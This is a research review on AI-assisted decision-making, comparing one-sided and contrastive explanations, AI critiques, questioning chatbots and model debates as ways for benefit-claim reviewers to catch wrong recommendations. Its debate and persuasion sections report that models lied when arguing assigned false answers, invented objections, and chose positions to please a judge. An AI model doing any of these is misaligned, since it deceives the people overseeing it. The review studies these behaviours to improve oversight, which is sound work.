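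The researchers analysed data from 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for a series of invented characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested Pilates. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. The contrastive explanation noted that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, and then explained why Pilates is better for flexibility. GPT-4 wrote both kinds of explanation. The AI's suggestions came from a simulation that was right on 10 of 14 questions.

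The researchers predicted the likely answer from other laypeople's choices. Another group chose first and then saw the AI's answer compared with their own. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with the help their group received, then five more alone.

| Help on the middle 14 questions | Correct with help | Followed AI when wrong | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
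| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more from seeing the AI's answer compared with a predicted answer than from a one-sided explanation. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or less than half a question out of five. People who had chosen first did not learn significantly more than those given one-sided explanations (0.16 standard deviations). Another group saw the AI's answer compared with a randomly chosen exercise and scored 41% afterwards.

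None of the comparisons reduced over-reliance, and accuracy with help on screen hardly changed. An agency might still value the learning, because reviewers who understand the rules better could catch more errors later. The experiment did not test whether they do, or whether the learning lasted beyond the session.

The result for the group that chose first contrasts with earlier studies, which found that people follow wrong advice less often after committing to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations in their study may have weakened this benefit by being more persuasive, since each one addressed the person's own choice and gave evidence that it was worse than the AI's. For the predicted answers, they say instead that the AI's suggestion looked good by comparison, because the alternative was an even worse exercise whenever the AI was wrong.

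The persuasion account is plausible but untested, and the design allows another explanation. When the AI was wrong, the researchers had it suggest the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose. Many participants who chose first had probably already picked that exercise. The system then gave them a one-sided explanation supporting their choice, so they never saw an argument against it. A system that objects only when it disagrees with the reviewer raises no objection to a mistake they share, which would keep over-reliance high even if the explanations had no special persuasive power.

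### Criticism of the reviewer's reasons

A system can also question how the reviewer reached a decision without giving its own answer. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built such a system for another house-price task, with 402 participants.

People chose a price band for a house, ticked the features that supported it and rated their confidence. A statistical model then calculated how its confidence in that choice would change if a feature were added to or removed from the list. If someone had overlooked the age of the house, for instance, the system asked how including it would change their confidence. It then showed how the model's confidence would change, and how often similar houses in the training data had sold in the chosen band. It could also ask the person to consider the features that best supported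 a different band. The messages came from fixed templates, so fluent writing contributed little to the results.

When the model was wrong, people who received this criticism agreed with its hidden prediction 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw a plain recommendation with an explanation. When the model was right, they disagreed with it 28% of the time, compared with 20%. This gives a d′ of 0.47 with the criticism and 0.39 with the recommendation, a difference well within the noise. The acceptance threshold was −0.34 with the criticism and −0.64 with the recommendation, so the criticism again mainly made people more sceptical.

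That did not help here, because the model was right about 80% of the houses. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had then found the right price band, the criticism would have helped more than the recommendation only if the model were right less than about 62% of the time. People who saw the recommendation were significantly more accurate than people with no AI, but people who received the criticism were not.

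Tian and colleagues also tested an analyst that gave evidence for and against every band, much like Le and colleagues' display. It also made people significantly more accurate than they were without AI. When their first choice differed from the model's hidden prediction, they switched to that prediction 39% of the time, compared with 41% for people who could see it and 24% for people who received the criticism. The analyst's evidence seems to have revealed the model's prediction.

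The criticism reduced over-reliance only among people who knew something about the property market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. That is mildly encouraging for professional reviewers, who know their field. But the researchers compared subgroups on five traits and several outcomes, and each participant saw only two wrong predictions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

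When Miller described Bluster and Prudence to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. Tian and colleagues got usable answers from 102 people who had worked with the criticism, and 75 of them said they would rather have a direct recommendation. Some found the criticism confusing, and one wrote that it "made me doubt my answers more". These participants had not tried the recommendation version, so they could only imagine how it would compare with the more demanding system they had used. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations to evaluative AI.

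### A chatbot that only asks questions

A gentler approach is to ask reviewers to reflect without telling them what might be wrong. The Behavioural Insights Team tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants answered questions designed to bring out well-known biases. Some had no AI, some could consult a chatbot, and others had to consult one before answering. One group's compulsory chatbot was told not to give answers but to ask open questions, such as how the problem would look from the opposite perspective.

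In one scenario, participants imagined being a taxi driver who takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Some learned that the trip went smoothly, and others that they got stuck behind a truck and the passenger missed the flight. Without AI, the bad outcome increased the share of participants who would choose the less reliable route next time by 32 percentage points. With a compulsory chatbot that gave direct advice, the increase was 10 points. With a compulsory chatbot that asked questions, it was about 25 points, not significantly different from the increase without AI.

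The results were similar for a scenario about money already spent on a meeting room. The unrecoverable cost swayed choices by 29 points without AI, 16 points with direct advice and about 24 points with questions. The questions did make people's answers to two moral dilemmas more consistent, though not necessarily better.

Direct advice worked in these scenarios because it was sound. In another scenario, about magazine subscriptions, the chatbot identified a decoy, an inferior offer meant to make an expensive one look attractive. It then recommended the expensive offer anyway, and the decoy influenced people who got this advice more than people without AI. The open questions were less likely to mislead people, but they also gave little specific help. For example, a reviewer who is asked "how would this look from the opposite perspective?" still has to find the mention of handrails in the physiotherapist's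 note.

BIT's trial can't show whether questions reduce over-reliance, because the participants had no recommendation to check. Many people also dropped out. Of those without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot that gave advice and 65% of those who had to consult the one that asked questions. BIT calculates that some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse if the people who left would have answered very differently from those who stayed.

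## People judging a debate between two models

In a debate, two models, or two copies of one, argue for opposite answers and reply to each other before a person decides. An ordinary two-sided rationale doesn't include these replies, and a chatbot that only asks questions leaves the reviewer to find the answers. In the benefit claim, one copy might argue for refusal, and the other might object that the claimant took a painkiller before her walking test. If she takes that painkiller every day, the first copy could point this out in the next round, showing the reviewer that the objection was weaker than it looked.

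### How a debate works

Researchers choose a question with two possible answers and assign one to each debater, regardless of which answer the model would have chosen. In the usual version, both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, so neither can see the other's. Each then reads the other's opening and writes a reply. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Some versions let the judge question the debaters between rounds.

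Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a false answer has to keep its story consistent for several rounds, while its opponent only has to expose one flaw. If so, judges can pick the correct answer even when they could not have found it themselves.

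A debate shows the judge arguments for both sides, with each side responding to the other, but no recommendation. It therefore tests a two-sided rationale, but not a model that argues against its own advice.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two rounds did not significantly help people answer hard questions about a text (recounted in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*). In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a story hidden from the judge, but only when the debaters were skilled humans, not GPT-4. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan,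 Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between models also helped. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question. Unlike a benefit reviewer, who can open the file, these judges depended on the debaters for every fact about the story.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Later experiments dropped the hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite relevant sources. Judges called each claim true or false before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions.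 There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Debate, correct before and after | Consultancy, correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. Consultancy hurt the mainstream judges and seemed to help the sceptics, so debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and a non-significant 4.7 points among sceptics. The difference between the groups may be due to chance (p = 0.13).

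Mainstream judges struggled with consultancy in large part because they abandoned correct answers, which they did in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, with an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancies.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with people who knew little about the topics, which included supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, then chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant. In one pair of statements, the first was that the United States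 held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded early research but lost interest after finding the idea unworkable.

| What people did | Judgements | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
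| Read a debate before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The last column gives accuracy before any discussion. The paper reports 507 participants, although the numbers in its results add up to 493.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is the paper's main result and the only significant gain in the table (p = .028, after correction for multiple tests). But that group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups that also read a debate and answered the same question again gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and this ten-point gain is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect.

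The changed answers are more informative than the averages. Of the 167 people in those three groups who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one, while 16% of the 157 who started with the right answer abandoned it. With a consultant, people gave up wrong and right answers at about the same rate (41% and 44%), yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while consultancy just made them change their minds. But the consultancy group made only 80 judgements, so the difference between the formats could still be due to chance.

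The debates may also have been easier to judge than real disputes. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to argue in line with a broader position on each topic. The debater defending the false statement about supersonic flight therefore also had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which anyone who remembered Concorde could reject. A wrong recommendation about a benefit claim would rarely depend on anything so easy to refute. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

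### Group votes and model judges

After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted some participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant with and without weighting, but weighting added only two correct groups out of 72.

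Discussion did not significantly change accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked to each other and from 54.3% to 57.1% when they talked to two models. People did become more confident. If the same holds for benefit claims, three reviewers who vote separately might do as well as three who meet, although either takes three people's time.

An agency could save that time by having a model judge the debate, but model judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant, and accuracy barely changed for GPT-4o and two Gemini models. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. On the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when given profiles modelled on the human judges, was right 78.5% of the time after a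 debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

### A consultant who is wrong half the time

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person checking one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But a win for debate over consultancy doesn't show that debate would also beat an ordinary recommendation with reasons, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and nobody would use a recommender that unreliable. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, while a reviewer who accepted every answer from a model with 90% accuracy would be right 90% of the time.

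Researchers use the even split to represent a worst case, in which the people giving feedback during training could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so their feedback did nothing to make the model truthful. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the split probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

The COVID-19 results allow a fairer comparison, because Rahman and colleagues report consultancies separately by whether the consultant was right. Combining their subgroups gives these figures:

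| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

If a consultant were right in a share *p* of cases, judges would match their accuracy with debate when

$$0.84p + 0.37(1-p) = 0.70, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \approx 0.70$$

With a more accurate consultant, the one-sided argument would lead to more correct decisions than the debate. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time. The break-even point has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. It is close to the 60% to 66% at which two-sided rationales and second opinions stopped helping in earlier experiments.

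This calculation assumes that judges would respond the same way to a better consultant. They would probably trust it more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. A real recommender also tends to make its mistakes on hard questions, where judges are less likely to notice them. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this with model judges, which were less accurate when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer itself than when it had been assigned one.

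The objection applies to accuracy more than to discrimination, which doesn't depend on how often the consultant is right. Consultancy gives a d′ of about 0.67 and a *c* of −0.66. The same judges' first answers, given before the consultant had argued anything, correspond to a d′ of 0.58 and a *c* of almost zero. The consultant thus made people readier to accept its answer and barely improved their ability to tell whether it was right. For debate, where there is no recommendation to lean towards, d′ can be estimated from accuracy *A* alone:

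$$d' = 2z(A)$$

This gives 0.67 before the debate and 1.05 after. Debate's advantage of 0.38 over consultancy barely exceeds its margin of error, but few of the designs so far have improved discrimination at all.

Carro and colleagues do not split their consultancy results in this way, but they asked their model judges for an answer before each debate. The five commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time. A participant who accepted those answers would have done far better than people did after reading a debate, and better than the best group vote.

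Despite that, debate can still serve its original purpose, which is to supervise models that might not honestly report what they know. Someone who suspects a model of lying can't safely accept its answer, however much it knows. But an agency that has measured its model's error rate on past claims has less reason to give up the model's recommendation.

### When the model chooses its own answer

Debate can also start from the answer a model prefers. Kenton and colleagues compared a consultant arguing for its own choice with a debate in which one side argued for that choice and the other opposed it. The judges were again models. They were much more likely to notice a wrong choice in the debate, but did somewhat worse when the choice was right. The chosen answer was right in 71% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task. Debate did not improve overall accuracy, and lowered it on questions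 about a hidden text.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried something similar with 192 people. Each answered four questions about law, medicine or the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could then chat with an older OpenAI model, knowing that it was right most of the time, and revise their answers. Half first read model-written arguments for both answers. The researchers had asked the model the same questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

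People who read both arguments finished with 73% accuracy and those who only had the chat with 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase people's improvement. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone (75%). On the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate (p < .001), and they did not seem to lose accuracy on the others. If this result holds, the arguments helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but the analysis was unplanned and each person had only one question that the model got wrong. A planned test of whether the arguments helped people move towards the model's answers more selectively found no significant effect.

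People gave the right answer in 72 of the cases where the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of those, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the chat, so these people may just have been following it rather than judging the arguments.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check a newer model's arguments for its own answers, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, and the model 75%. Half of the freelancers also received a model-written, prioritized list of questions to research. Experts had confirmed that when the model was wrong, at least one question on the list could lead to the error. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time. A counter-case that points to something checkable may therefore fail if the useful pointer is mixed in with others.

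### Why one round did not help with uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposed analyses, much like a one-round debate, and the raters were about as accurate as people with no help. This may be because the analyses never answered each other. However, Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did just as well when debates were cut from three rounds to one, and Khan and colleagues reported much the same. Replies may matter more to human judges, who can lose track of two long analyses that never address the same point.

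The choice of cases is a more likely explanation. Jain and colleagues used sentences on which their assistant kept reaching different verdicts, so both analyses were honest attempts and the premise of debate hardly applied. But leading models mostly got the statements about technology right, so one copy of Claude could argue for the correct verdict, which it would probably have reached anyway, while the other had to invent a case against it.

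The judges also differed in what they could find out for themselves. The fact-checking raters could search the web and were right just over two-thirds of the time without help. The participants in the technology experiments had no sources and at first did no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Both results fit this explanation, although the judges of COVID-19 claims started at 63% accuracy and still improved.

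Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time rather than from the debate. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. measured the same people before and after a debate, whereas Jain et al. compared separate groups. Consultancy judges also answered twice and did not improve, but they saw wrong arguments in half of their sessions, which could have cancelled out any benefit from thinking again.

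Neither debate experiment had a group that saw only the facts and sources the debaters used. In the fact-checking experiment, sources and quotations alone worked better than opposed analyses, so they might have produced much of the gain on the COVID-19 claims too. The missing comparison matters most for uncertain cases. An agency would send those to a person, since it can do well by accepting the model's answer where the model is usually right. But a debate between two copies of an unsure model may reveal little.

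## Whether the more convincing side is the correct one

When debates led people to the right answer, the arguments for it must usually have been more convincing. Many readers of a two-sided rationale just compare the two texts, as in 41.8% of the readers' explanations from Si and colleagues' two-sided group. This also helps them only to the extent that the more convincing text tends to be correct.

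Suppose a reviewer always follows the side that reads better. An argument may have an advantage *t* because its side is correct, and an advantage *b* because its side is the one the model recommends. If both are on the same scale as d′, a right recommendation has *b* and *t* in its favour, while a wrong one has *b* in its favour and *t* against it:

$$z(H) = b + t, \qquad z(F) = b - t$$

So d′ = 2*t* and *c* = −*b*. Only the advantage of being correct helps the reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the model writes better for whatever it recommends, the reviewer becomes more likely to accept its recommendations. For example, if the recommended side reads better 75% of the time whether or not it is right, a reviewer who carefully compares both columns will still approve 75% of the wrong refusals.

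### Arguing against its own view

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated each other over three rounds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, not a person, chose the winners.

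All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own belief. A model told to argue against its own recommendation would therefore make a weaker case against it than for it. This does little harm when the recommendation is right, but when it is wrong, the counter-case is the text the reviewer most needs.

But the advantage may have come from the judge, Haiku. It picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which model argued for it, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. Many of the dilemmas have an answer that most models would give. If Haiku shared the debaters' beliefs, the side they believed in would win even if they argued it no better than the other side. Each model argued both sides, which prevents an easy position from favouring one model but doesn't make the two positions equally easy to defend.

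A separate test gave the opposite result. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but doubt how far it applies to models. Perhaps a debater on the unpopular side has to work harder and still loses because the judge disagrees with the position.

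If models argue more convincingly against their own views, a reviewer who marked both texts for clarity and evidence might prefer the counter-case even when the model was right to recommend refusal. If an agency asked a model to grade the counter-cases, a high grade might likewise mean only that the model had argued against its own view.

The order of speaking also mattered. In some debates, one side replied to the other within the same round, and Haiku favoured this second speaker far more often than expected by chance in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker can respond to an argument before the round ends, and nobody answers its final message. A counter-case usually has both advantages because the model writes the recommendation first. This could lead reviewers to reject too many correct recommendations. If the model wrote the two texts separately, neither could respond to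 the other, but the reviewer would lose the replies that may make debates useful.

When the researchers described a judge whose character clashed with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the side that judge would like. A system that has information about a reviewer's leanings and can choose what to argue might therefore raise objections the reviewer already agrees with.

### Persuasive wording and human readers

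How persuasively an explanation is worded seems to affect people less than whether they get an explanation at all. Marusich and colleagues predicted that participants would follow GPT-4o more often, and judge less accurately, as its explanations became more persuasive. Neither happened, and the extremely persuasive explanations mainly made people slower. About 30% of participants who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation did better than the model, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

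Model-written explanations helped far more in the law-school experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Its 80 participants, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions, and the model was right on six. People who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and people who also saw its explanation were right 72.5% of the time. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. The model's explanations helped both when its answer was right and when it was wrong, so they did more than make people more willing to accept its answers.

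The evidence on wrong answers is limited because it comes from only four questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from the model's errors, and these are unlikely to be correct for both.

Logic questions are self-contained, which probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments, but not all of it. The law-school researchers also tested visual puzzles, which are self-contained too, and the explanations did not help there. People who read them corrected only 16% of the model's errors, the lowest rate of any display, although the differences between displays were not significant. The researchers suggest that readers had to translate the words back into shapes. An explanation may need to be in the same form as the evidence, as a written explanation would be when the evidence is a written rule and a physiotherapist's note.

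The experiments differed in other ways too. The law-school participants earned money for each correct answer, while Marusich and colleagues paid a flat $5. The law-school explanations came from a newer model, GPT-5.

### An arguing assistant and a bare hint

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the effect of an argument from the effect of naming an answer. In one of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability and logic, then received advice on five of them. Some students exchanged messages with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer. Others saw only a line stating that one answer was correct.

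On the last of the five questions, the advice was always wrong. The researchers chose a question that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

| Advice on the first four questions | Assistant argued | Bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
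| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Overall, the arguing assistant talked 42% of people out of a correct answer, compared with 17% for the bare hint. People who were told the correct answer after each question learned to distrust a bad adviser. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

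Arguments gave people some information about which answer was true. On the first four questions, in the groups without feedback, people who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. The d′ was about 0.9 for arguments and −0.2 for hints. But each assistant was either always right or always wrong on these questions, so the gap for arguments may partly reflect what people had learned about their assistant. The gap was smaller on the first question, at 65% versus 59%.

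A fairer test pools 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the assistant's answer was independent of its record. The assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The gap was larger when people had been more confident in their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate a gap of about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%, mainly because people who were confident and correct resisted false arguments.

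In the formula, *t* was close to zero for people who were unsure. The false arguments read about as well as the true ones, and only readers who already knew something could tell them apart. A reviewer who has read the claimant's file might therefore benefit from a counter-case that would mislead a colleague who hasn't. However, the researchers had allowed the assistant to lie, and participants heard only one side. An opposing argument might have exposed some of the lies.

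People were worse than models at defending false answers, so their arguments were a better guide to the correct answer. In the last experiment, human advisers persuaded others 65% of the time when assigned the true answer and 33% when assigned the false one. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%. These figures give a d′ of about 0.8 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5, though the difference could be due to chance. Human advisers were also about as persuasive when arguing for their own first answer as when arguing against it (50% and 48%). A colleague who writes a counter-case may therefore not have the handicap that Carro and colleagues found in models.

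### Advocates and explanations before model judges

Experiments that use models as judges can cover far more arguments than experiments with people. They do not prove how people would respond, but they show what can happen when a judge relies on the text it is given.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so competent lawyers could defend either side. Four models wrote arguments for both parties. Twenty judge set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning, then decided the cases, each time reading arguments by two different advocates.

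The better advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. If skill made no difference, the figure would be 50%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to 91%. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases can't explain these win rates.

A better advocate might win by finding points the other missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in the real case. This did not significantly reduce the better advocate's lead for any judge. When a model argued against a copy of itself, the copy with the summary won slightly more often. The legal content therefore had some effect, but much of the better advocates' lead seems to have come from how they presented it.

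Using a stronger model as the critic could therefore make a counter-case more successful against both right and wrong recommendations. But the cases in the experiment had no agreed answer, so it can't show whether the more skilled arguer would also win when one side is plainly wrong.

Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency between runs. With no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could differ in up to 15% of trials, more than the 11% that changed when the order was reversed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, two runs could differ in up to 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed 18%, so order does seem to have mattered there. Three set-ups consistently favored the first party, and five favored the second.

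A judge can also look impartial because it can't tell good arguments from bad. The smallest version of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill. But it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order changed, and it abandoned its original decision 82% of the time when it read an argument for only one side. A human reviewer who accepts about half of all recommendations could likewise be weighing the arguments carefully or guessing.

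In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models judge whether proposed answers to questions about images, such as charts or medical scans, were correct. Of these answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the explanations.

| Explanation with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | *c* |
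|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Deliberately persuasive | 87.4% | 70.1% | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average acceptance rates. Cai and colleagues made the same calculation for each judge and found a clear shift in the threshold but no clear change in discrimination. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, which hid a much larger rise in the acceptance of wrong answers.

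The researchers tried 41 persuasive techniques, including threats, and found that they added nothing on average. The most rhetorical did no more damage than the plainest, which resembles what Marusich and colleagues found with people. Contrary to the trend, two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation.

Judges accepted answers slightly less often when the explanation was generic text that mentioned nothing in the image, and much less often when it came from another question. Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, made them reject more wrong answers on average, though the conservative instruction made one model slightly worse.

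### Invented objections

A model told to object will usually write something, even if the recommendation is sound. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, Guttenbeil (2026), a lawyer, describes asking AI to attack strong legal documents and reports that almost every time "the AI does not find the weak points; it manufactures them". The critique looks rigorous until someone questions it closely, so it is a hazard for people without expertise. This is one lawyer's impression, and writers don't always recognise the weak points in their own work. Song's experiment gives a rough idea of how often critics raise unfounded objections, since only about 30% of their points matched a planted error.

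Jones and colleagues found that their models made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations when arguing for a false answer and in 7% when arguing for a true one. An ordinary instruction to object would probably produce fewer false statements, because it wouldn't allow the model to make things up. An objection can also be right despite containing a false detail. For example, GPT-5 correctly argued that the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball, but it repeatedly gave a height for Mount Everest that was several times too large.

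In the mobility claim, the model might invent the objection that the physiotherapist stopped the test because the claimant was in pain, which the reviewer can check against the note. The reviewer will have more trouble when the model makes a true fact look more important than it is, such as the hour the claimant spent lying down at a clinic that asks every patient to rest. Even trained readers struggle with this kind of distortion. The two researchers who tagged conversations for Jones and colleagues agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they tagged.

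An agency could require every objection to quote a line from the file and use software to confirm that the line exists. This would catch made-up evidence but not exaggeration. The agency could also let the model report that it has no serious objection, which Carro and colleagues ruled out by forbidding their debaters to concede. It would then need to test the system on past claims with known outcomes. If the model objected to correct refusals about as often as to wrong ones, an objection would give the reviewer almost no evidence that a refusal was wrong.

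### Feeble counter-cases

A weak counter-case can also make a recommendation look tested when it hasn't been. "The claimant may find walking harder on some days" is an objection to refusing the claim, but it gives the reviewer nothing to look up. A reviewer who finds it unconvincing might refuse the claim with more confidence than before. No published experiment seems to have varied the strength of the counter-case while keeping the recommendation the same, so it is unclear how often this happens. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet wrote hedged rationales for correct answers, which at least shows that models produce weak arguments without being asked to.

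The closest evidence comes from conversations in which the assistant stopped defending its assigned answer. Assistants conceded in 8% of conversations when that answer was false and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Assistants told to argue that it would reach half its ten-day size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9, conceded in 54% of conversations. People who had disagreed with the assistant adopted its assigned answer 8% of the time if it conceded and 71% of the time if it didn't.

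A concession was therefore an excellent clue to which side was correct, but only because the models generally answered the questions correctly. If a model wrongly recommends refusal, the same error may lead it to concede when it argues the other side. Newer models may not concede at all. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most trouble.

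Weak counter-cases can be detected by planting known errors in some recommendations and checking whether the counter-cases identify them. Another test takes past recommendations that turned out to be wrong, removes the model's verdict, and asks people which side is more convincing. If they choose the side the model recommended more than half the time, *b* is larger than *t*, and the counter-case is too weak in the cases where it should win.

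An agency could also use Cai and colleagues' control, showing some reviewers a generic objection with no details of the claim. If those reviewers rejected as many recommendations as reviewers who read the real counter-cases, the content of the counter-cases would not be affecting the number of rejections.

Feedback taught Jones and colleagues' participants to distrust a bad adviser, so it might help with both faults. But those participants learned the correct answer within moments. A benefits office may wait months to learn from an appeal that a refusal was wrong, and it will hear nothing from claimants who never appeal.

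## Physicians, court reviewers and data analysts

Jones and colleagues found that false arguments worked less well on people who already knew something about the question. That should favour professional reviewers, who have training and experience that most participants in these experiments lacked. But professionals also have caseloads, and they may trust their own judgement more than they should.

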